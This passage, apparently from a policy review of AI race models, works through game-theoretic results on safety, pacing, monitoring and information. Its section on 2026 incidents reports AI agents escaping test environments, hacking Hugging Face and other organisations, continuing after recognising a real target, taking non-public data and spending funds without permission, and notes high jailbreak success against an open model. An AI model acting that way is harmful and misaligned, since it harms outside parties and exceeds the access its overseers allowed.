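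The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival deploys now, with the same chance of failure, which is why the follower's payoff contains (1 − π)D. If the rival would hold back too, the payoff is 0 for waiting and −0.6 for deploying for a prize of 3, so D determines the choice. Tan accepts this and contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), where players choose whether to race at all and a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. He assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. He also grants that if reliable monitoring showed the rival to be far from deployment, the leader could weigh the danger normally again. The paper therefore proves less than its abstract suggests. It shows that fear of a catastrophe fails to deter a player who is certain that someone else is about to take the same risk anyway,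 and a warning shot could weaken that certainty.

The result also depends on the footnoted assumption that Tan's game stops at the first deployment. Suppose a second player can deploy afterwards, with its own 20% chance of ruining everyone. Deploying would then raise the total risk from 20% to 36% and add 1.6 to that player's expected loss from ruin. Because it can avoid this added loss by staying out, the ruin term affects its decision again, and a larger D makes it more reluctant to deploy.

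### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 two leading labs disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems while the labs were testing them.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had left an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The models also used a few accounts on other companies' services, including one at the cloud platform Modal. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that they got in through an interface a customer had left open and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. News reports nevertheless often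 list Modal as a second company that OpenAI's models hacked.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access at three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic calls the incidents mainly an operational failure, because it had told its models that they had no internet access when a misconfiguration meant that they did. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One older model recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, while the newest stopped when it realised.

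In October OpenAI disclosed seven incidents of misaligned behaviour by its models (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission*, 2026). In one case, models that users had asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took records that weren't public (Kovacs, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, 2026).

None of this was a disaster in the model's sense, and it can't be used to estimate the probability of catastrophe. But it is evidence about how harm arises, and it contradicts the footnote's account. The harm occurred while the labs were still developing and testing, before any race had finished. It came from more than one lab within a few months, so one lab's accident neither ended the competition nor prevented the next accident. A system can also hurt outsiders without ever reaching the market, so a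 lab's release decisions don't capture all of its safety level.

The victims were also third parties, whom the standard model leaves out. Hugging Face's staff, for example, had to contain an intrusion that began as another company's safety test. In the model, a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, so teams have a strong selfish reason to avoid it. They have a weaker reason to avoid harming outsiders, unless courts, customers or regulators penalize them for it. If a third of the harm falls on outsiders, a lab makes the same choice as if its leaders had underestimated the danger by a third. In the earlier calculation, an underestimate of that size halved the safety level of two labs with e = 0.5.

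The incidents are consistent with the idea that the most capable systems are the most dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic were both at the frontier, and a model such as Fudenberg and Koh's, where danger comes from the frontier and can arrive at any time, fits July 2026 much better than the standard model does. The evidence on labs further back is harder to fit into either model.

### Followers and open releases

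Z.ai, a Chinese lab also known as Zhipu AI, released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and later at 4 to 7 months, so the gap had narrowed. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another lab, outperformed GLM-5.2.

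Z.ai announced the stronger GLM-5.3 in August and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released the weights soon afterwards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), testers at Irregular, a security firm that also works with Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was a record for an openly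 available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

A follower that is less capable than the leader can therefore still add danger by releasing its model's weights. Users who download the weights can remove the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Closed models aren't secure either, and the testing group Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two of them. But a lab can repair a closed model, while nobody can recall open weights, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

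In the standard model, the leader's care prevents harm with probability s. When followers can also cause a disaster, it can instead give defenders a head start. In April Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, anyone with enough computers could get a comparable ability. The head start may be very valuable, depending on what defenders do with the time and how far behind the follower is.

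It is less clear whether open releases have caused serious harm. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers found a system that wrote and launched attacks with no human involved. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals who take over other people's poorly secured AI models and use them to steal credentials. Neither case shows that the attacks depended on a follower's open release.

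*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the best case for doubt. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that little had changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos itself leaked. Then came a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people nicknamed Black October. Lambert largely stands by his view but is now nervous about it, and thinks "fine" understates an expensive period of repair. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a follower's open model, to help limit the damage done by agents from OpenAI, the leader, which is the reverse of what a simple ranking of careful and careless labs would suggest.

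The evidence so far suggests only that followers can contribute to everyday harms such as hacking, and that the standard model is wrong to set their contribution to exactly zero. Nobody has measured how large that contribution is.

### When only the winner matters

Armstrong and colleagues had in mind the first extremely powerful AI, not hacking, and for that danger their footnote is close to true by definition. If a system escapes human control and its developers can't get it back, the lab that built it was first, and nobody is left to race. Under the footnote, that lab counts as the winner whether the system escaped in a test or after release. The winner-only rule fails for accidents that people survive, because the other labs then carry on and can have accidents of their own.

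The rule also assumes that if the winner's system is safe, everyone else's systems are no longer dangerous. That is true only if the winner can then stop rivals from building an unsafe system, or if its own system can protect the world from theirs. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a key open issue is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) doubts that it could, because of copying and theft and because several rivals might reach advanced AI at about the same time.

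The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is therefore right for loss of control over the first superhuman system, provided that the system's abilities grow so fast that no rival arrives before its owner can act. A race has a finish line under the same condition, so anyone who rejects the finish line, as Arbel and Tokson do, should also reject this assumption.

The winner-only rule can make a large difference to the estimated risk. Suppose a careful lab has a safety level of 0.9 and a careless one 0.5, and the careful lab wins. Under the winner-only rule, the risk is 10%. If the careless lab deploys its own system a few months later and nothing stops it, the risk is 55%. If the winner has an even chance of stopping it, the risk is about 33%.

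These numbers also affect the argument that a careful lab should race to beat a careless one, which is Tan's saviour premium. Under the winner-only rule, winning the race cuts the risk from the careless lab's 50% to the careful lab's 10%. If the careless lab would deploy regardless, the careful lab's system only adds a second chance of failure, so joining the race raises the risk from 50% to 55%.

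## What changes when rivals can watch and answer each other?

A lab might hold back if it expected its rivals to notice and hold back too. The standard model rules this out because its teams choose only once, so nobody can punish a team for cutting corners or reward it for taking care.

### Restraint that depends on the next round

Two labs with μ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capability would each have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both were fully safe, twice the 0.25 they get at equilibrium. But a promise of full safety wouldn't hold, because if one lab keeps it, the other does best by lowering its safety to s = 0.82, which lets it win about two-thirds of the time and raises its expected payoff to 0.54.

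Suppose the same labs run a series of such races, and each stays fully safe for as long as the other does. A lab that cheats gains 0.04 in that race and loses 0.25 in every later one. The arrangement therefore holds if each lab gives the next race at least 15% as much weight as the current one. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and the threat to abandon restraint for good after one violation a grim trigger.

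Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that a one-round model can't show whether such threats would work. They also find ordinary repeated games too simple, because every round starts afresh, while a lab that cheats in an AI race keeps what it has built.

In Han and colleagues' evolutionary game, copycat players respond to their rivals, but in a short race they do no better than players who are always safe. An unsafe rival gets ahead in the first step and stays ahead after the copycat speeds up, so the copycat never gets any of the final prize. Copying therefore doesn't change the 78% threshold at an unsafe speed of 1.5.

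Copying helps more in a very long race. If others discover unsafe conduct 10% of the time, always-safe players beat unsafe ones when the risk of a setback is above 56%, while copycats do so above 25%. Part of that advantage appears to come from an error in the payoff formula, which applies the risk of a setback to unsafe players but not to copycats that have switched to unsafe conduct. Applying it to both raises the copycats' threshold to about 49%. If others discover unsafe conduct half the time, always-safe players win at any level of risk, and copying is the weaker strategy.

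A rival's response deters cheating only if it comes before the cheater gets what it wanted. That timing is hard to achieve in a race with one big prize at the end.

### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes a two-firm game with no final prize. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g below 1, and a shared disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above that threshold.

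Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans of action:

- Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed.
- Under the pacing profile, firms that are level at the threshold both move at speed g, exactly as fast as safety improves. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. Level firms that are already above the threshold pause until safety catches up, unless it is too far behind to be worth waiting for.

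Suppose r = 0.2, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Two firms start level at the threshold, each earning 1 per period. If both pace, their profits grow by g(α − β) = 0.05 per period with no danger, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.2 − 0.05) = 6.7. If both race, profits grow twice as fast but might end at any time, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.1 + hazard). The two values are equal at a hazard of 5% per period, and both firms prefer pacing at any higher hazard.

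When the hazard is below 5%, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium because either firm would gain by racing instead. At a hazard of 4% the firms race, although the chance of a disaster within ten periods is 33%. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

At a hazard of 10%, firms can keep pacing without a contract. If one firm breaks away, the other immediately races after it, so the first firm takes on the danger and gains almost no lead. Its future is then worth 5 instead of 6.7.

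### Why racing can survive

Racing is also an equilibrium at 10%. Suppose each firm expects the other to race whatever happens. If one of them slows to speed g, the danger doesn't fall, because the rival sets the frontier. The slower firm loses ground, and its future is worth 2.9 instead of the 5 it would get by racing. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

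The racing profile stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 15% here. A firm that is ahead of its rival and exactly at the threshold can slow to speed g and avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. It gives up 0.15 per period in profit growth, so slowing is worthwhile if the hazard is above 0.15. When both firms slow down together, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.05, because its rival isn't gaining on it. Both profiles are equilibria when the hazard is between 5% and 15% because a firm gives up more profit growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival.

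Faster safety progress lowers both limits, to 1% and 3% at g = 0.9. If the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

Firms that have already passed the threshold face a harder choice, because their existing systems stay dangerous while they wait. At a hazard of 10%, pausing is worthwhile only if safety catches up within 2.3 periods. Otherwise, both firms race even under the pacing profile. If real labs are already far beyond what safety research can handle, this model gives little reason to expect them to slow down on their own.

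Cooperation also isn't always safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that if r plus the hazard is below α, both firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns advancing into the danger zone than by pacing. In the example, this is possible at hazards between 5% and 10%.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. In their model, a new capability is invisible to the rival, earns no money and creates no danger until it is deployed.

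A firm can now race unseen for L periods. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L that it never loses. In the example, at a hazard of 10%, their formula gives cheating a value of 10 − 5e^(−0.1L). With no lag, that value is 5, the same as racing together. At a lag of 4.1 periods, it reaches 6.7, the value of pacing. With any longer lag, cheating is worth more than pacing, so firms can no longer sustain pacing.

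| Hazard per period | Value of racing together | Equilibrium profiles with no lag | Longest pause worth taking | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.1 | racing | none | none |
| 6% | 6.3 | racing and pacing | 0.6 periods | 0.7 periods |
| 10% | 5.0 | racing and pacing | 2.3 periods | 4.1 periods |
| 14% | 4.2 | racing and pacing | 3.3 periods | 13.1 periods |
| 16% | 3.8 | pacing | 3.6 periods | any |

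With one-year periods, a lag of about eight months is enough to prevent pacing at a 6% hazard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, who can track a lab's internal progress, would shorten the lag and make pacing easier to sustain.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If hidden models were dangerous from the start, a cheater would face the danger before earning anything from it, so cheating would be less attractive than the formula implies and pacing could survive longer lags. But Fudenberg and Koh find that level firms can still end up racing at any lag and any hazard if they expect each other to race.

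### When firms doubt each other

In the companion paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop. The danger comes from building stronger systems, which Gan calls step hazard, so it ends when both firms stop. The firms keep earning from what they have already built.

Competition can push firms further than a firm without a serious rival would go, even if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. In one example, where two firms split a growing market, a firm whose rival never gets started would stop at a capability of 1.9. Two competing firms stop between 1.9 and 3.5, and the hazard is nearly twice as high at 3.5 as at 1.9. If it takes long enough for a firm to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

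They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. Reasonable firms can still stop in two ways. Both can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other sees this and follows.

Faster news about rivals makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival follows sooner. But it undermines an agreed stopping date, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop, and with fast news it doesn't have to wait long. In the paper's numerical example, each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. An agreed stop can then work if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, and stopping first works if it takes less than about 0.6. Between those values, the firms always race to disaster. Better monitoring could therefore make things worse if it speeds up news enough to undermine an agreed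 stop but not enough to make stopping first work.

The example assumes a hazard of 1 per period, which makes a disaster likely within a single period. This is why even a little trust is enough to make stopping worthwhile. The numbers don't apply to AI labs, but the temptation to wait and check probably does.

### Does information help or harm?

The standard model seems to recommend the opposite of monitoring, because its teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested this by adding luck. In their version of the game, two states race and the one with the higher score usually wins, but not always. A state's chance of winning is

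1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6 and an 88% chance at m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the game becomes the standard model.

Luck matters most when the states are level and know it. A small cut in safety then raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times the cut. Balancing that gain against the loss gives a safety level of s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.9, level states choose a safety level of 0.74 when m = 3, 0.37 when m = 6 and 0.11 when m = 20, compared with zero in the standard model.

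Luck therefore removes much of the danger of public information, which comes from near-ties. It more slowly reduces the danger of private information, which comes from races between two weak states. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. The difference is small at the extreme, where the standard model's formulas give a risk of 49.5% for both. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, which is consistent with that part of the original claim.

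Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as researchers become more certain how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and spent heavily to get one.

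Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate their argument with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed that the Soviets were ahead in a close race, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme.

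These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because each has many other possible causes. The missile build-up also continued after the Americans learned they were ahead, which secrecy can't explain.

Much of the disagreement about information arises because the models use the word in two senses. In the standard model and in this extension of it, players learn once how capable their rivals are and can't respond to anything their rivals do. In the games by Fudenberg and Koh, firms keep learning what their rivals are doing and can respond. Knowing that a rival is level with you is dangerous if you can't respond to its next move, but it may be harmless if you can, because any attempt to pull ahead gives the rival a reason to try to catch up. Armstrong and colleagues anticipated part of this in a footnote, saying that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements. Emery-Xu and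 colleagues also expect information to play a different role where agreements are possible.

An evaluator who reports that a lab isn't secretly speeding up will probably also reveal how far ahead or behind it is. Publishing both facts seems likely to help if the labs can detect and respond to each other's moves over a long period, and to do harm if one of them believes it is about to win permanently.

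### Waiting to learn

Rivals who can act over time can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice as a game between two states. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. It can wait or deploy, and if it deploys, it can use the strongest version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. The strongest version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, unless the state has reached level 3, where the technology is safe. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster.

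If two states at level 2 both wait until one reaches level 3, each wins half the time, so the expected payoff from waiting is −e/2. Deploying early changes that payoff to 0 if it succeeds and −1 if it causes a disaster. At e = 0.6, a state would accept a 1% chance of disaster for as little as a 2.3% chance of winning at once.

Safety research can make a disaster more likely in this game. In one example, with e = 0.3, deploying the strongest version at level 1 or 2 has some chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if they draw level. If it is below about 17%, both states always deploy the strongest version. Research that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall risk of a disaster from about 4% to about 17%, because both states start deploying the strongest version.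 More research would eventually make the race safer, but only once the technology is far less dangerous.

In the standard model, when capabilities are public, a closer race is always more dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the effect depends on enmity and on the lagging state's chance of winning. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it already has, it gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is low, or the laggard has little chance, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues conclude that greater openness could raise or lower the risk, since it can make a laggard that would have gambled more cautious but can also turn one with little chance into a serious competitor.

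They report the safest equilibrium whenever there are several, so their figures are best cases. They also assume that states respond only to current knowledge levels, not to past conduct, which leaves out promises and punishments.

In Stafford and Trager's model, rivals can watch and respond to each other. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up the most dangerous kind of research. This can work where the laggard would refuse payment because it foresees that the leader, once far enough ahead, would have no reason to keep paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. When the prize is large, the deal holds only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. It can hold even if neither side can fully verify what the other is doing.

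Stafford and Trager's example for this is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with civilian nuclear power if they don't pursue weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances are also part of the reason. The comparison with AI is loose, because the same knowledge often makes an AI system both useful and dangerous.

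### What the dynamic models leave out

The results on pacing are for two firms. If a third lab raced no matter what the others did, two labs that held back would reduce the danger only until the third overtook them. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh say that the upper limit on how far firms go holds for any number of firms, but only if each firm sees immediately when another stops and all are known to be rational.

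In the model, the two firms are also identical and agree about the danger. Suppose instead that, in the example, one firm believes the hazard is 4% and the other believes it is 10%. The first would break away from any pacing arrangement, because it believes racing is worth 7.1 and pacing 6.7. Disagreement about risk can therefore prevent restraint even if each firm sees everything the other does.

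The model fixes safety progress at g, whatever the firms do. If labs that slowed down moved researchers and computing power to safety, pacing would be worth more. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 while the firms pace would lower the hazard at which they start to prefer pacing from 5% to 4%. But if safety researchers need stronger models to study, g might fall when the labs slow down, and a fall to 0.4 would raise that threshold to 6%.

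The model also has no regulator, because Fudenberg and Koh ask whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without one. A government could remove the racing equilibrium by fining any firm that moved faster than g, provided it could measure g and observe the labs' internal work. In 2026 the US government did hold back some models, so that year's slowdowns don't test whether firms slow down voluntarily.

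## Can the models' numbers be checked against data?

Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can pace each other if the hazard is high enough, but nobody knows whether the hazard at real labs is that high. The other race models depend on numbers that are just as uncertain. Nobody has measured how much a lab's leaders would mind losing to a rival, what finishing first is worth, how likely a disaster is, or how much speed a lab gains by skipping a precaution.

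Most modellers therefore predict the direction of an effect but not its size. They can argue that more enmity makes a race more dangerous, but they can't say the risk is 42%. Sometimes even the direction depends on a number nobody has measured, as with the effect of a chip tax in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

Observing labs' behaviour may not be enough to determine the model's inputs, because different inputs can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose we knew that three labs in the no-information version of the standard model had each chosen a safety level of s = 0.5. Since s = μ/(en), μ must be 1.5 times the enmity e. The labs could be hostile with large differences in skill (e = 1, μ = 1.5), or half as hostile with smaller differences in skill (e = 0.5, μ = 0.75). Reducing enmity by 0.25 would raise the safety level to 0.67 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

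### A race with numbers attached

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan, is the fullest attempt to quantify an AI race. Its model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three identical labs compete, and each one's compute doubles every six months. A lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research, a fixed share of its choice into capability research, and the rest into serving customers. Research speeds up as models improve, but quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. A lab that cuts its capability research share from 50% to 25% therefore finishes only about four months later, after 22 months instead of 18.

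The hazard equation comes from Gan's work on pauses. In it, a growing stock of safety knowledge reduces both state hazard and step hazard. A year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the hazard at every later level of capability. Each lab contributes a third of the industry's hazard, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs.

The labs also compete for a commercial prize. If T is the month in which a lab finishes, its chance of winning the prize is

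e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs)

Here κ is the strength of the contest. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time. Being early helps, but it is less decisive than in the standard model. The losers also keep their businesses. The prize is worth three times as much as each lab's business, or half of the industry's total value.

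Each lab weighs a month of delay against the hazard that the month would remove. If one rule bound all three labs and maximised their joint value, delay would be worthwhile whenever a month removed at least 0.0025 of cumulative hazard, or 0.25% in Gan's units. That is just the monthly discount rate, since a delay that everyone shares doesn't change who wins. A racing lab demands much more:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

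N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of industry value. The first term is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, an effect Gan calls the hazard externality. The second term arises because a lab that slows down alone loses part of its chance of the prize to its rivals.

| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
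|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

### Where the inputs come from

The 18 months, 50% and 75% for racing labs are inputs to the model. Two of them come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the group put together in about a week in the summer of 2026. In the example, outside assessors put the risk at 75% at full speed and at about 40% if the government capped each company's risk. The group called itself "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and gave its numbers "for the sake of example".

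Gan works out how productive safety research is by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for a different policy. Gan acknowledges that applying the figure to a pause is an assumption. The assumption matters because if the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, no contest strength would make racing labs choose a 50% research share.

Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then solves for the strength of the contest, κ, that makes this their best choice. At that research share, another month of delay would remove 8.3% of hazard in Gan's units. Impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. κ therefore also includes any other reason labs have to hurry.

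Optimism is one such reason. If we read the full-speed risk as what the labs believe, the formula for the hurdle shows how much optimism could matter. Labs that believe the risk is 75% choose a 50% research share if the contest strength, κ, is 0.075. If they believe it is 25%, κ has to be only about 0.01, which means a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.12. If they believe it is about 12%, they choose 50% with no contest at all. Below that, Gan finds that no contest strength fits, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push research above 50%.

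In the surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5% to 10%. The surveys covered a broader question than a full-speed takeoff, and lab leaders may be more worried than the average researcher. Still, the same 50% could come from a fierce contest between frightened labs or from no contest between fairly relaxed ones. Weakening the contest would slow the frightened labs a great deal but would not affect the relaxed ones, which would need better evidence of the danger to slow down.

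### How much the contest explains

Gan's main result is that the contest explains over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points that a common rule would remove. But if each lab first starts counting all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance of the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

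Gan reports both orders and their average, and repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25%:

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap the contest explains, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21, and the hazard externality explains more of it on average than the contest does. The claim that a common rule would improve safety therefore holds at both risk levels, but the claim that commercial rivalry is the main problem holds only when the risk is very high.

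The results also depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts 36 months at full speed, a common rule still lowers the risk from 75% to about 4%, and the contest's average share is 69%. If it lasts less than about 13 months, no κ makes 50% research an equilibrium. In a short takeoff, a month of delay still adds about as much safety knowledge, but the same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. A nine-month takeoff adds 6.4% a month, compared with 2.6% for an 18-month takeoff.

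Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasters give medians of 9 to 18 months for this period, so nine months is not an extreme case, and the calibration fails at some of the forecasts it draws on. These forecasts also depend heavily on modelling choices. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could move the start of the takeoff from 2028 to 2049.

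Gan also tries keeping κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it. Labs facing a nine-month takeoff then put 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and the risk is 77%. Removing the contest first still closes about 91% of the gap, so that finding holds, but labs no longer choose the assumed 50%.

The predicted risk from racing changes a lot with two other inputs, the strength of the contest and the number of labs. Halving the contest's strength gives a risk of 49%, and doubling it gives 81%. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. The AI Futures Project's example has three frontier companies, while Epoch AI counts five labs at the frontier of AI compute.

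The 69-month figure depends on an annual discount rate of 3%, which is very low for a technology investor. At 9%, a shared rule that maximised the labs' joint value would give the same result as removing the contest does in the table, 55 months and a 12% risk. The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months throughout, which would multiply compute by about 2,900. This growth is why labs can finish the takeoff with 0.06% of their compute, which by then is more than three times what the racing labs used for research at the start.

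### The policy results

Gan's policy numbers are more useful if we know which assumptions produce them. If one lab cuts its research share to the 0.06% that a common rule would require, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the lab instead cuts its research share to 5% or 10%, it achieves 28% or 30%, respectively, of the reduction from a common rule with the same limit.

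Much of the 27% follows from the assumption that each lab creates a third of the danger. If the rivals didn't slow down at all, the risk would still fall to 61%, achieving 20% of the common rule's gain. The rest depends on how rivals react, and it isn't certain whether they would slow down or speed up. Under Gan's formulas, rivals slow down in response to a little restraint if the prize is more than three times the value of each lab's business, and speed up if it is less. Gan assumes it is exactly three times. If only the most advanced lab creates danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game, restraint by one of three equally advanced labs wouldn't reduce the danger.

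In the model, each lab also picks one research share for the whole takeoff, so no lab can slow down because a rival did or speed up to punish cheating. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold depends partly on this assumption. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sometimes keep such a pledge because they can respond to each other.

In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from racing only from 75% to 53.6%. Safety research makes speed less dangerous, so the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. If they kept it at 50%, the risk would be about 46%, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Under a common rule with the same 25% for safety, the risk would be 4.1%. The racing result assumes that labs can take the compute from customers without losing money they need, since Gan leaves customer revenue out of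 their payoffs. A lab that relied on that revenue to buy chips could speed up less.

This is also why Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits and sets no speed limit, to lower risk without slowing the race. The estimate can't show whether the audits will work, because the model represents safety only as a share of compute.

A common rule lowers the risk by less if other countries can catch up. The version that lowers it to 6% takes 51 months longer than racing, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up if American labs halted. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule leaves a risk of 47%, compared with 75% under racing. The 47% figure is a fairer estimate of what the United States could achieve alone.

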